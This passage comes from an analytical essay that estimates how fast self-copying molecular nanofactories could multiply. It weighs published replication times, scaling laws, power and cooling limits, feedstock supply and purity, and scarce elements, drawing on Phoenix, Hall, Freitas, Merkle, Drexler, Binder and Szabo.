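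The same method can be repeated. Suppose each new design is 5.8 times as complex as the last but copies itself twice as fast. Each generation of machines then takes half as long as the one before to build the next. If the first step takes 100 hours, the second takes 50 and the third 25, and the whole series takes less than 200 hours however many designs it includes. Limits on materials and energy would eventually end the speed-up, but Hall expects the designs to run out first, since they would all have to be ready almost at once. A superintelligence that could design quickly would gain the most from this method, but only if its designs worked without long testing.

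In the Foresight Institute's *Limited, expensive nanofactories*, Hall later drew a different lesson from specialization. Simple machines that do one job are cheaper and faster than general ones at every stage of production, so billion-dollar plants should be able to make tabletop nanofactories long before the tabletop machines can make each other. An AI that wanted more computing hardware could use a large plant just as well, but it would have to pay for and build that plant by ordinary means. It would then lose the advantage of a small first investment, which is what makes exponential copying so appealing.

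### The fabricator that the design takes for granted

The fabricator in Phoenix's design has to take molecules from solution, carry out the reactions, shape the parts and assemble them into devices as complex as itself, all inside a cube 200 nanometres wide. It has almost no sensors to check the work, because the design relies on each operation giving the same predictable result.

The nearest thing to a model for a self-copying nanofactory is Merkle's paper design, which has a pair of three-legged positioning devices inside a neon-filled graphite shell. The whole machine floats in liquid and runs on pressure pulses. Phoenix notes that Merkle does not list the chemicals it needs, or even the elements. One misplaced atom among the 25 million in the shell could let in contaminants and ruin the product. Merkle presented the design as a step in a search for simpler ones and wrote, in a passage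 quoted by Freitas and Merkle, "Today, we are unable to build any assembler."

Phoenix argues that anyone who had built a working fabricator would already have reliable diamond chemistry, working sliding joints, and software that turns a shape into a sequence of operations. The factory could reuse all three, so the remaining work would be mostly mechanical engineering. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't show that anyone can build the fabricator, which involves the hardest chemistry.

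Supporters of the technology acknowledge the gap. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* begins by stating that a great many challenges stand in the way of demonstrating feasibility. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) finds the book's mathematics good enough to be interesting but judges that even Drexler's arm, with about four million atoms, is not well understood. One of Phoenix's blocks can hold 350 times as many atoms. Rintamaki also expects the step from working assemblers to large objects, which Phoenix considers straightforward, to be harder than theory suggests.

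### The equipment around the factory

selenite0 thought the basic design could be made to work, but not at the speed Phoenix claimed, because a new factory is useless without its supporting equipment. Each copy would need a 200-kilowatt power supply, a cooling unit able to keep the fluid ice-cold in any weather, and protection from vibration. Making the factory itself might take only a small fraction of the total time.

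Phoenix conceded part of this in a reply to selenite0, saying that the coolant would circulate through "a rather large cooling plant", whose mass Phoenix had not calculated. Phoenix thought vibration was less of a problem, because machinery as small as a fabricator vibrates billions of times a second and ordinary sound would not disturb it. selenite0 pointed out that the blocks grow from nanometres to centimetres as they move through the factory, so almost any outside vibration would be close to the natural frequency of some stage.

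Phoenix and selenite0 also disagreed about how long the cranes would take to move blocks through all the stages. Phoenix allowed a few seconds, while selenite0 calculated 23 minutes, even with several cranes working in parallel. If a product cycle lasts three hours, as Phoenix assumes, the longer time would extend it by only about an eighth.

The missing cooling plant could matter far more. The factory makes four kilograms per cycle, so making a hundred kilograms of its own support equipment would add 25 cycles to the three or four that Phoenix counts for each copy. Equipment made by a nanofactory might be much lighter than today's, as Phoenix argued for electric motors, but it would need new designs. Buying the equipment instead would make the factories' growth depend on ordinary suppliers again.

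## How long would each doubling take?

Published replication times for molecular machines range from about 100 seconds to 28 hours, leaving aside Hall's deliberately extreme case of two milliseconds. All of them are calculations from designs on paper. For a single fabricator, the calculation is a simple division:

replication time = atoms in the copy / atoms placed per second.

The estimates differ mainly because their authors made different assumptions about the second number.

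### One machine copying itself

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) examines how quickly free-living replicators could consume the biosphere. Such a machine needs to make only copies of itself, so Freitas assumed a minimal design of at least 70 million atoms, with two of Drexler's manipulator arms and a simple computer. At a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in 70 seconds, which he rounds to about 100.

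Drexler's 1986 replicator works at the same speed but takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, mostly because he left a wide margin for error. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, he adds up the parts, gets less than 150 million atoms, and then assumes a billion.

| Machine | Atoms to place | Atoms placed per second | Replication time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's minimal replicator | 7 × 10⁷ | 10⁶ | about 100 seconds |
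| Drexler's replicator of 1986 | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 1,000 seconds |
| Merkle's assembler, as adapted by Phoenix | 10⁹ | 10⁵ | 3 hours |
| Merkle's assembler, as published | 10⁹ | 10⁴ | 28 hours |
| Hall's single arm | 10⁷ | 10² | 28 hours |

Hall's and Drexler's arms both make a million movements per second. But Hall assumes that placing one atom takes 10,000 movements, including those needed to discard a used tool and fetch a new one, while Drexler's arm adds an atom or a small group of atoms with every operation. Hall's assumption means that his arm builds 10,000 times more slowly.

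Merkle's assembler is slow because it receives its instructions as pressure pulses through the surrounding liquid, at ten million pulses per second. It builds two copies of itself, totaling a billion atoms, and destroys itself to release them, so the population doubles every 28 hours. Phoenix replaces the pulses with direct digital control. Merkle had calculated that the internal mechanisms could run ten times faster without the pulses, which gives a doubling time of about three hours. He also told Phoenix that a hundredfold increase "should work if you're careful", which would cut the time to about 15 minutes. Phoenix thought this might be too aggressive and called three hours "plausible, though not defensible".

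These estimates can be roughly checked against the distance an arm has to travel. According to Freitas, Drexler's arm performs a million operations per second because its tip moves at one centimetre per second along arcs of only 10 nanometres. A fabricator that builds something its own size has to reach further, and Phoenix assumes that the arm in Merkle's design moves about 100 nanometres per atom. At one centimetre per second, each movement takes ten microseconds, so the arm places 100,000 atoms per second, the rate used in the three-hour estimate. The shorter doubling times therefore require a faster arm, a shorter reach, or feedstock molecules that each deliver several atoms.

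Freitas considers tip speeds of up to 100 centimetres per second, which might cut the replication time to one second, but he calls this "probably unachievable". A faster arm gives off much more heat, and hot parts jitter more. In one of his examples, a tiny force sensor gives a wrong reading 0.2 percent of the time at room temperature, 3 percent at about 230 °C and 16 percent at about 730 °C.

Supplies might not arrive fast enough either. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, notes that a part two nanometres wide, drifting in water at body temperature, moves only about 26 nanometres in a microsecond. A machine that needed a new part every microsecond would have to fetch each one or have it delivered. Freitas also imagines a first assembler of 100 million atoms, which a hundred microscope tips, each placing one atom per second, would build in about 12 days. If the number of assemblers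 then doubled every 100 seconds, there would be some 3 × 10¹⁴ of them after 80 minutes, weighing about half a gram in total. Even in this very favorable example, building the first machine takes about 200 times as long as all the copying.

The only measured times in this range come from living things. The fastest natural replicators are certain bacteria, which divide every 15 to 20 minutes. They show that an object of roughly this size can copy itself in minutes. They are weaker evidence about how fast a machine could build in diamond, because they are soft and watery and need specific food, temperatures and acidity.

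### From a fabricator to a factory

A factory takes longer to copy itself than a fabricator takes to make one block, because much of the factory doesn't make blocks. Phoenix notes that a factory made entirely of working fabricators could copy itself in one product cycle. The actual design also has walls, cranes, computers and spare fabricators, so it needs three or four cycles per copy, or 9 to 12 hours if each cycle takes three hours.

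Drexler's factory in *Nanosystems* is faster. It weighs about one kilogram and makes about one kilogram of products per hour. Freitas and Merkle explain that it could therefore copy itself in about an hour if it could make all of its own components. Other sources take different figures from the book. Freitas quotes 1,000 seconds, and GiveWell quotes just under three hours.

Building the first full-size factory from a single fabricator takes longer than copying a finished factory. Phoenix allows two cycles for each of the first 12 doublings, three cycles for the first production module, and at least five for each of the remaining 44 doublings. The total is 250 to 300 cycles, or roughly 40 days. This estimate assumes that each device does no further work after building its successor, and it excludes time for any redesign.

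The 40-day estimate depends almost entirely on the length of a cycle. If a cycle took 15 minutes, the same 250 to 300 cycles would take about three days. If it took 28 hours, as in Merkle's original design, they would take ten months to a year. With 15-minute cycles, the time needed to move blocks through the factory would also begin to matter, since selenite0 estimates it at 23 minutes.

Hall made a similar calculation for copies of the simple arm. After 60 doublings, or 69 days, the arms could together place 10²⁰ atoms per second, about seven grams of carbon per hour. Matching the output of Phoenix's factory would take about eight more doublings, or another nine days. Hall and Phoenix start from quite different machines and both estimate one to three months. Their agreement is weak evidence, though, because each chose a plausible speed for a machine that nobody has fully designed.

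Once a ten-kilogram factory is running, reaching a million tonnes takes about 27 more doublings. At 9 to 12 hours each, that is 10 to 14 days. On these assumptions, going from the first fabricator to a million tonnes of factories would take less than two months.

The last of those doublings would add half a million tonnes in about half a day. Phoenix estimates that a one-gigawatt power station could power the production of about 12,000 eight-kilogram factories per day, not counting the energy needed to make feedstock. At that rate, the last doubling alone would need the output of about 10,000 such stations. The figure of 10 to 14 days therefore assumes that everything the factories need is already available.

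### When a new copy starts work

The growth rate also depends on how soon a copy becomes useful. Freitas and Merkle compare several cases over 20 cycles. If each copy starts work when it is complete, the population doubles every cycle and reaches about a million. If each part starts work as soon as it exists, the population grows 2.72-fold per cycle, doubling every 0.69 cycles, and reaches several hundred million. If each copy needs one further cycle to mature, as in Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits, the population reaches only about ten thousand.

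A nanofactory would probably need some time to mature. Somebody, or some machine, would have to unfold it, fill it with coolant, connect it and test it. Suppose that copying takes a time T, that preparing each copy for work takes a further time d, and that working factories keep copying meanwhile. The growth rate λ then satisfies

1 = e^(−λT) + e^(−λ(T + d)),

and the doubling time is 0.69/λ. For a factory that copies itself in ten hours, a one-day delay raises the doubling time to about 20 hours. A delay of a week raises it to about 57 hours, and the 27 doublings to a million tonnes then take about nine weeks. The doubling time stays well below a week because the older factories don't stop to wait for the newer ones.

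### Do bigger machines copy themselves more slowly?

Large animals generally reproduce more slowly than small ones, which might seem to rule out a ten-kilogram object that copies itself overnight. Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, most of them only proposals, and drew a trend line through them:

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ M^(1/4),

where t is in seconds and M in kilograms. Something 10,000 times heavier takes ten times as long. A one-kilogram organism takes about seven months, and one with the mass of Phoenix's factory about a year. Phoenix's 9 to 12 hours is thus 700 to 1,000 times faster than the trend, and Drexler's one-kilogram factory is nearly 5,000 times faster.

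The formula makes the trend look tighter than it is. Freitas and Merkle measured replication time by cell division for bacteria, time to first flowering for trees, and length of gestation for mammals and birds. A newborn mammal is far from a full copy of its mother. The formula gives 1.6 years for a 70-kilogram organism, but a human pregnancy lasts nine months and growing up takes well over a decade.

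The large machines on the chart are proposals, so their positions reflect what their designers expected. A 100-tonne lunar factory studied by NASA would copy itself in one year, while the formula gives ten. A 443-tonne space probe that Freitas designed would take 54 years, while the formula gives about 15. Both points lie close to the line on a chart that covers nearly 20 powers of ten in mass. A simple LEGO robot that researchers built copies itself much faster than its mass would suggest. Freitas and Merkle point out that replication time also depends on the number of parts, how much processing the raw materials need, and how much of the machine's control is external.

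They draw an economic lesson from the trend. A factory that takes between a month and a year to copy itself needs roughly 2 to 20 years for a millionfold expansion, by which time it may be nearly obsolete. A replicator that takes 1,000 seconds needs 20 doublings, or about five and a half hours. (The book prints 200,000 seconds, which appears to be a slip for 20,000.)

Hall found a steeper law for one kind of nanofactory. Consider a factory in which every stage of convergent assembly is an exact scale model of the stage before it. Finished blocks leave through an opening, and they move at the same speed whatever the size of the factory. Output therefore grows with the area of the opening, or as M^(2/3), while the mass to be copied grows as M. Dividing one by the other gives

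t ∝ M^(1/3).

A factory 1,000 times heavier would take ten times as long to copy itself, compared with 5.6 times under the biological trend. Freitas and Merkle add, in their account of the proof, that a factory could in principle match the biological exponent if its passages grew in length and width at different rates. Hall cautioned that it "remains to be seen" whether anyone can design real machinery that way.

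Phoenix's factory avoids Hall's law over the range that matters here. Each assembly stage contains eight of the stages below it and delivers eight times as much in the same product cycle, so output grows in proportion to mass. The opening through which the product leaves is far from its limit, since a 10.5-centimetre cube that emerges once every three hours needs to move at an average of only about ten microns per second. Past a certain size the opening would become a bottleneck, but an owner could then build more factories of the same size instead of larger ones.

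This is also the best reason to expect a nanofactory to double faster than the biological trend predicts for its mass. A nanofactory resembles a colony of microbes more than an animal of the same weight, and a kilogram of bacteria can double as quickly as a gram if every cell is fed and cooled, so the relevant mass is that of a single fabricator. For a fabricator of the size Phoenix assumes, the trend predicts a doubling time of about 22 minutes, and the three-hour estimate is about eight times as long. Drexler's 1,000 seconds almost exactly matches the trend, and only Freitas's minimal replicator is clearly faster.

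But a colony packed into a box has to move food in and heat out, as an animal does. The explanation of the biological trend that Freitas and Merkle cite is based on the branching networks, such as blood vessels, that supply large bodies. Phoenix handles the problem with outside pumps and separately cooled slabs. Freitas and Merkle think that molecular replicators could well be 10 to 100 times more efficient than living ones of the same size, though they would then use more power in the same volume.

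### The limit set by power

Suppose that making one kilogram of factory takes e joules, and that each kilogram of factory can use p watts. Then the factory cannot copy itself in less than

t = e / p.

The mass cancels out, so a smaller machine doubles no faster unless its size lets it use less energy or handle more power per kilogram. If new parts start work as soon as they are built, the doubling time can fall to 69 percent of this value, but no lower.

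Phoenix budgets 5 × 10⁸ joules per kilogram and 200 kilowatts for the 9.4-kilogram factory, or about 21 kilowatts per kilogram. At that power, the factory would need at least six and a half hours to make its own mass. It takes about seven, so it could not run much faster without more power and cooling. To copy itself in 1,000 seconds using the same energy per kilogram, it would have to draw 4.7 megawatts.

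Estimates of the energy required vary far more than estimates of arm speed. Freitas and Merkle collected several, and the table below combines them with Phoenix's figure. The last column assumes every system can use 20 kilowatts per kilogram.

| Process | Energy per kilogram copied | Shortest replication time |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly reversible molecular mills (paper design) | 10⁵ J | 5 seconds |
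| *E. coli* growing on sugar (calculated from sugar consumed) | 4.8 × 10⁷ J | 40 minutes |
| Chemical processing in molecular manufacturing (high estimate) | 10⁸ J | 1.4 hours |
| Phoenix's factory (paper design) | 5 × 10⁸ J | 7 hours |
| An early assembler by Merkle and Freitas (paper design) | 0.4–1.5 × 10¹⁰ J | 2 to 9 days |

If mills could recover nearly all the energy they use, power would hardly limit the factory, and the doubling time would depend on the supply of molecules or the speed of the machinery. Without that recovery, replicating in a few minutes requires extreme power levels.

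Freitas assumes that machines that feed on living matter need about 10⁸ joules per kilogram to copy themselves, so copying in 100 seconds takes a megawatt per kilogram. At the density of the small assembler in *Nanomedicine*, about 2,400 kilograms per cubic metre, that is 2.4 × 10⁹ watts per cubic metre. Freitas says that living things use 10² to 10⁶ watts per cubic metre and that nanomachine designs typically need 10⁵ to 10⁹, so a 100-second replicator would exceed the top of the nanomachine range. A replicator using 10⁹ watts per cubic metre would take about four minutes to copy itself, and one using 10⁵ would take about four weeks.

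The minimum doubling time is much longer if the system has to build its own power supply. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* (2026) starts from the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to generate the energy used to make it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days, and an economy that depends on such panels cannot grow faster than they return the energy used to make them. Binder designs a very light system around a plastic solar film of about 100 grams per square metre, meant to last only a year. Its doubling time is between about ten days and a month, counting transmission lines, the factories that make everything, and delays.

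That calculation assumes conventional manufacturing, without atomic precision. But Binder argues that a nanotechnological economy would face the same costs if it had to store power overnight and send it over long distances. If it did all its work locally, the thickness of the solar film would become the main limit, and Binder cannot rule out that energy production would double in several days.

Applying the same idea to Phoenix's factory gives a similar range. Averaged over day and night, Binder's film delivers about 40 watts per square metre, so a 200-kilowatt factory needs 5,000 square metres of it. That much film weighs about 500 kilograms, more than 50 times as much as the factory. If making the film took the factory's usual 5 × 10⁸ joules per kilogram, the whole system would take about 15 days to copy itself, or about ten days to double if each piece of film began generating power as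 soon as it was made. A film ten times lighter would cut the copying time to less than two days. These figures leave out the batteries the factory would need to run at night.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, reaches a comparable estimate by a different method. It uses biological analogies and the way production has improved with experience to argue that nanobots could eventually replicate in a few days or weeks. At ten days per doubling, the 27 doublings from ten kilograms to a million tonnes would take nine months.

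## Where would the raw materials come from?

The replication times in published designs are calculated for a factory that never has to wait for feedstock. In most designs the feedstock is a simple hydrocarbon, a molecule that contains only carbon and hydrogen, and both elements are plentiful. The harder questions are how pure the feedstock must be, how fast suppliers can deliver it, and what to do about the few scarcer elements.

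### What the machines would consume

*A proposed metabolism for a hydrocarbon assembler* (Merkle, 1997) describes reactions that would turn butadiyne, a straight molecule with four carbon atoms and two hydrogens, into the reactive tools that a fabricator needs. But butadiyne stored in solution readily links into long chains. For a later design, Freitas and Merkle chose acetylene, which has two carbon atoms and two hydrogens and links up this way only with a catalyst, an infrared laser or extreme pressure.

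Freitas and Merkle's fabricator floats in liquid octane that contains dissolved acetylene. A short piece of carbon nanotube, set in a block of diamond, captures as many as four acetylene molecules. The block slides through the fabricator's wall like a drawer, and a rod pushes the molecules into a chamber where a reactive tool picks them up. By their count, each copy of the fabricator contains about 195 million carbon atoms and 8.7 million hydrogen atoms, plus 30 silicon atoms and 30 tin atoms for the tips of its tools. About a dozen molecules of an additive supply the silicon and tin.

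Acetylene has one hydrogen atom for every carbon atom, but the finished machine needs only one for every 22. The fabricator removes the surplus hydrogen by making octane and releasing it into the surrounding liquid. Balancing the atoms shows that about 43 percent of the incoming carbon would leave in the octane. Building a large factory would therefore take nearly twice its mass in acetylene, unless other equipment turned the octane back into feedstock.

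The price of carbon depends heavily on which molecule supplies it. *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory* (Freitas, 2006) quotes 31 cents per kilogram for wholesale propane and about $18 for acetylene, which is unstable and must by law be shipped in special tanks. At those prices, the carbon for a million tonnes of factories would cost about $380 million if bought as propane or $20 billion as acetylene, before any losses. A large project would presumably make acetylene on site from a cheaper gas.

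### Why purity matters

Building a fabricator with a billion carbon atoms would take at least 500 million acetylene molecules. If one molecule in a million were an impurity, about 500 impurities would enter the fabricator doing the building, and any of them might bond to the unfinished work. Phoenix concludes that the fabricator itself needs a final purification stage. Buying perfectly pure feedstock would be a poor alternative because ultrapure complex chemicals can cost thousands of dollars per gram.

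Drexler's proposed purifier is a sorting rotor, a wheel with 12 pockets around its rim, each shaped to hold one kind of molecule. The pockets fill on the side facing the liquid, and the wheel carries them to the inside, where rods push the molecules out. Freitas calculates that a rotor of about 100,000 atoms could sort a million small molecules per second. Some impurities would fit the pockets well enough to get through, so the molecules pass through several rotors in a row, while other rotors remove the most likely impurities. Even if only one in a billion of the starting molecules were the right kind, five stages should leave less than one contaminant in ten billion.

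On these figures, purification would require little extra hardware. Ten rotors would add a million atoms to a fabricator that may contain more than a billion, and suppliers could deliver ordinary industrial gas. But the figures are calculations for a device that nobody has built. The rejected molecules would also collect in the liquid outside, so a working factory would have to keep replacing or cleaning that liquid.

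### How much carbon there is, and how fast it arrives

In 2000, Freitas compiled estimates of the Earth's carbon. The last column below shows how many times over each stock could supply the carbon for a million tonnes of factories made entirely of carbon.

| Where the carbon is | Amount (kg) | Million-tonne batches |
|---|---|---|
| Air | 5.2 × 10¹⁴ | 520,000 |
| Living things | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 million |
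| Oil | 1–3 × 10¹⁴ | 100,000–300,000 |
| Coal | 1–2 × 10¹⁶ | 10–20 million |
| Methane under the seabed | 1–2 × 10¹⁶ | 10–20 million |
| Carbon dioxide dissolved in the sea | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 38 million |
| Carbonate rocks | about 10¹⁹ | 10 billion |

The figure for air looks about a third too low, apparently because Freitas treated parts per million by volume as parts per million by weight. The correction makes no difference here because a million tonnes is a tiny share of every stock in the table. However, 20 more doublings would use as much carbon as all living things contain.

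Delivery is a much tighter limit. The world produces somewhat more than 300 million tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas a year, mostly propane and butane. Supplying a million tonnes of carbon would take 1.2 million tonnes of propane, or about a day and a half of that output. But if factories copy themselves in 9 to 12 hours, as Phoenix's design implies, the last doubling would need 600,000 tonnes of propane in about half a day. That is more than the world produces in that time, and other customers already use nearly all of the world's output.

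If a project could buy one percent of the supply, its factories could keep doubling until they weighed about 3,000 tonnes. After that, the supply of feedstock would limit growth to about 6,700 tonnes a day, however fast the machines worked, and the factories would take five months to reach a million tonnes. With unlimited feedstock, they would grow from 3,000 tonnes to a million in about four days.

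Natural gas is far more plentiful. The world produces about three billion tonnes a year, and four hours of that output contains a million tonnes of carbon. Natural gas is mostly methane, which has four hydrogen atoms for each carbon, so a project would need chemical plants to convert it. Phoenix suggests that nanofactories could build compact versions of these plants.

A single factory might be able to get its carbon from air. A copy of Phoenix's factory contains 9.4 kilograms of carbon, the amount present as carbon dioxide in about 44,000 cubic metres of air. To collect it in ten hours, a fan would have to move a little over one cubic metre of air per second, and the equipment would have to capture all the carbon dioxide. Turning the carbon dioxide into feedstock would take much more energy than using a hydrocarbon.

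Governments could also gain some control over nanofactories through their feedstock. Freitas expects that governments might restrict home nanofactories to piped or bottled gas and ban private equipment that makes feedstock from air. A government could stop a factory that relied on this gas by cutting it off, but it would have less control over one with its own supply.

### How one scarce element slows everything

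A factory that is 99.9 percent carbon still stops if it runs out of the other 0.1 percent. A NASA study of self-copying lunar factories, which Freitas and Merkle summarize, divided closure into three tests of whether a system can make every kind of part it needs, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A machine added to make a missing part may itself need parts that the system can't make. Early studies of manufacturing in space found that a system could supply 90 to 96 percent of its own materials. Engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts", because people also have to get vitamin C from outside their bodies.

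Freitas estimated how much a scarce element would slow a machine that feeds on its surroundings. He divided the element's share of the machine by its share of the best available source, either living matter or the Earth's crust:

k = share needed / share available.

Some of Drexler's machine parts are about 8 percent sulfur by weight, but the human body, which Freitas uses to represent living matter, is only about 0.2 percent sulfur. To get enough sulfur to copy itself, a machine with the same composition as those parts would have to process about 41 kilograms of living matter for each kilogram of its own weight. If it processes material at a fixed rate, copying takes up to 41 times as long as it would if the machine could use all the material.

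| Element | Share of machine parts | Share of best source | Multiplier k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur | 3.7–8.0% | 0.197% (living matter) | 19–41 |
| Fluorine | 0–0.8% | 0.030% (crust) | 0–26 |
| Nitrogen | 3.6–25.2% | 1.3% (living matter) | 3–19 |
| Phosphorus | 0–9.4% | 0.71% (living matter) | 0–13 |
| Carbon | 19.9–57.7% | 22.9% (living matter) | 1–3 |

These shares come from only three designs: a fine-motion controller, a neon pump and a gear. Two of them are more than half silicon, so a factory that handled only carbon and hydrogen could not make them as designed. Designs without sulfur would avoid its multiplier, and Freitas thinks careful design could largely remove the problem for phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine.

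The multiplier also matters much less to a factory that buys its feedstock. Oil refineries produce sulfur in bulk as a by-product, so the factory would not have to extract it from plants or rock. Silicon and tin make up only about two millionths of the acetylene fabricator's mass. A million tonnes of these fabricators would contain about a tonne and a half of tin, and the world mines roughly 300,000 tonnes of tin a year.

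### What computers need besides carbon

Microelectronics usually comes first in lists of vitamin parts. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman's explanation that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of microchips, but they reply that the ratio would be far better at molecular scale. They estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as one of its products and needs 24 days to make its own weight in chips. Drexler's arm would weigh about 50 times as much as one of its own parts and could place its own weight in atoms in four seconds.

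This answers the objection about weight if the arm works, but it doesn't show that an arm limited to carbon and hydrogen can make a good computer. Today's chips are made of silicon with small amounts of dopants, elements such as boron and phosphorus that control how the silicon conducts electricity. The chips also need metal wiring, and metal contacts where the wiring meets the silicon.

Carbon could replace some of this. Phoenix notes that diamond insulates, graphite conducts, and carbon nanotubes can be metallic or semiconducting depending on their structure, so some electronic logic might need no other element. The question doesn't arise for the computers in Phoenix's own factory, which are mechanical. But nanotube transistors in laboratories have often used palladium contacts, and the world mines only about 200 tonnes of palladium a year. A million tonnes of computers would need five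 years of that output if palladium made up a thousandth of their mass, but only one tonne if it made up a millionth.

Most dopants would be easy to supply in the quantities needed. The chemistry would be harder, because each new element needs a feedstock molecule, a matching pocket in the sorting rotors, a tool to carry it, and reactions that reliably put it in place. A factory that can copy itself from acetylene may therefore be unable to make the processors an AI would want.

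### Would a machine that can eat anything copy itself slowly?

In *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing* (1994), the computer scientist Nick Szabo argued that a replicator probably has to trade generality for speed. Bacteria copy themselves quickly but depend on other organisms for food. Szabo suggested that the simplest replicator that can support itself may be the lichen, which grows slowly. By analogy, molecular machines might make a narrow range of products very fast without being able to copy themselves.

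An experiment from the 1960s supports the first part of this. The microbiologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's genetic molecule, an RNA strand 4,500 units long, in a test tube with a steady supply of everything needed to copy it. Freitas and Merkle recount that within 70 generations, mutants only 220 units long had replaced all the others. The mutants copied themselves much faster, but they had lost the instructions for making what the tube supplied and could not survive outside it.

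Other evidence from biology suggests that relying on simple raw materials can slow replication only modestly. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in a rich broth and roughly once an hour on sugar and simple salts. Many algae double within a day on little more than light, carbon dioxide, water and minerals. Lichens grow slowly, but that may be more because they often live on bare rock with little water or food than because they are self-sufficient. Freitas calculates that a machine one micron across could copy itself from air and sunlight in about 10,000 seconds, but it would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which he says would be very difficult.

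Freitas and Merkle also object to the idea that copying from refined ingredients is not true replication. They call this the "fallacy of the substrate" and illustrate it with a robot that copies itself by putting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. The robot does replicate, but only as fast as somebody supplies the nearly finished robots.

A simple model shows how much self-sufficiency might cost. Suppose a factory copies itself in time T when feedstock is plentiful. It also has to build a plant that extracts the feedstock from raw material. Each kilogram of product takes k kilograms of raw material, and the plant can process its own mass of raw material in time τ. To keep up, the plant must weigh kτ/T times as much as the factory, so the time to copy both is

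T + kτ.

Air contains one kilogram of carbon in about 5,700 kilograms. If the plant that extracts the carbon could process its own mass of air every second, a factory that copies itself in ten hours would need about an hour and a half more. If processing that much air took a minute, the factory would need four extra days, and if it took an hour, about eight extra months. A sorting rotor could in theory move its own mass of acetylene in a twentieth of a second, but a complete plant would also need fans, pipes and reactors, and no published nanofactory design includes such a plant.

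Szabo also objects that a small diamond-like replicator may be impossible, because the number of possible designs is limited and making the last one percent of its parts might require more new machinery than it could also make. He admits that nobody has a good theory of how complex a replicator must be, and he expects automated design tools to help with the search. He also thinks the origin of life suggests that solutions may be common. The acetylene fabricator avoids part of the problem by taking its silicon and tin from outside, but that design, too, exists only on paper. Demonstrating a complete set of working reactions would address Szabo's objection better than estimating the world's carbon supply.

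## How much energy would the growth take, and where would the heat go?

A project would have to supply electricity as fast as its nanofactories used it, because electricity is much harder to store than acetylene, which the project could stockpile for months before the first nanofactory was ready. Almost all of that electricity would leave the factories as heat. The power needed and the heat released both depend on how much energy it takes to build one kilogram. Published estimates of that energy, all calculated from designs on paper, differ by a factor of about 100,000.

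### The energy cost of a kilogram

Phoenix starts with the energy needed to place a single atom, measured in zeptojoules (10⁻²¹ joules). Random thermal motion at room temperature amounts to about 4 zeptojoules per atom.

The chemistry costs about 1,000 zeptojoules. Each carbon atom in diamond has a half share in four bonds, which comes to about 1,100 zeptojoules. Phoenix assumes that the factory loses roughly this much, because the tool may snap into place when a bond forms. A stiffer machine could resist the snap and recover the energy, as if from a compressed spring. Friction costs another 4,000 or so, about half of it in the sliding rods that carry instructions from each module's computer to its fabricators. The computers themselves use perhaps 1,000. That makes 6,000, and Phoenix allows 10,000 to be conservative. A kilogram of diamond contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so the cost per kilogram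 is

10⁻¹⁷ J × 5 × 10²⁵ = 5 × 10⁸ J,

or about 140 kilowatt-hours. (Phoenix's figure of 12,000 factories a day per gigawatt implies about 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. The calculations below use the lower figure.) Chemistry accounts for only a sixth of the itemized losses, so better engineering could save a good deal. Using more rods and moving them more slowly, for example, would cut the cost of delivering instructions.

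Drexler estimates that ordinary, irreversible methods would use 100 megajoules per kilogram, a fifth of Phoenix's figure. That is 2,000 zeptojoules per atom, which Freitas compares to the energy of the strongest carbon bonds. Drexler also calculated that if every step were reliable and nearly reversible, a factory might lose as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, or 2 zeptojoules per atom, which is less than the energy of an atom's thermal motion. Freitas knew of no design that could lose so little, and doubted that early machines would be much more efficient than living things. Plants and other organisms that live on sunlight use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they capture.

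The 0.1 megajoule figure covers only the energy lost as heat inside the factory, so it assumes a feedstock that already contains enough chemical energy. Turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes about 33 megajoules per kilogram, as much as burning the diamond would release. A factory that got its carbon from air would need at least that much energy, however efficient its machinery.

An early fabricator that Freitas and Merkle designed to run on sound waves is at the other extreme. The bonds in one copy account for 0.22 nanojoules, but the machine would receive between 14,200 and 56,800 nanojoules while building it, so its efficiency is about 0.001 percent. That is roughly 10¹⁰ joules per kilogram of fabricator, which would cost $100 to $400 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. An appendix to their book gives 3.8 × 10¹² joules and about $100,000 per kilogram, but both figures appear to be a thousand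 times too high.

Early popular accounts were more optimistic. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* estimated that building a product would take about as much energy as burning an equal mass of wood or coal releases, or around a dollar's worth of electricity per kilogram. Phoenix's later, more detailed energy budget is more than ten times as high.

### Two hundred kilowatts in half a cubic metre

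Phoenix's factory uses 2 × 10⁹ joules to make four kilograms in three hours, an average of 185 kilowatts, which Phoenix rounds to 200. The factory has to shed this heat, about as much as a hundred boiling electric kettles give off, from half a cubic metre while staying at 0 °C.

The coolant absorbs 120 megajoules per cubic metre as its ice capsules melt, so the factory needs a little under two litres of it per second. The factory holds about 230 litres, so outside equipment has to refreeze the entire supply roughly every two minutes. Phoenix expects refreezing to take only a fraction of the factory's own power. Moving 200 kilowatts of heat from 0 °C to outside air at 30 °C takes at least 22 kilowatts in theory, and real refrigerators need several times that. An ordinary commercial chiller that can remove this much heat weighs more than a tonne, over a hundred times as much as the factory.

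Large groups of factories would produce heat on a scale that engineers already handle. Five thousand factories would draw one gigawatt of power and shed it all as heat. A nuclear power station that delivers one gigawatt of electricity sheds about two gigawatts of heat into a river, the sea or cooling towers. However, people take years to build cooling plants of this size.

### When the grid runs short

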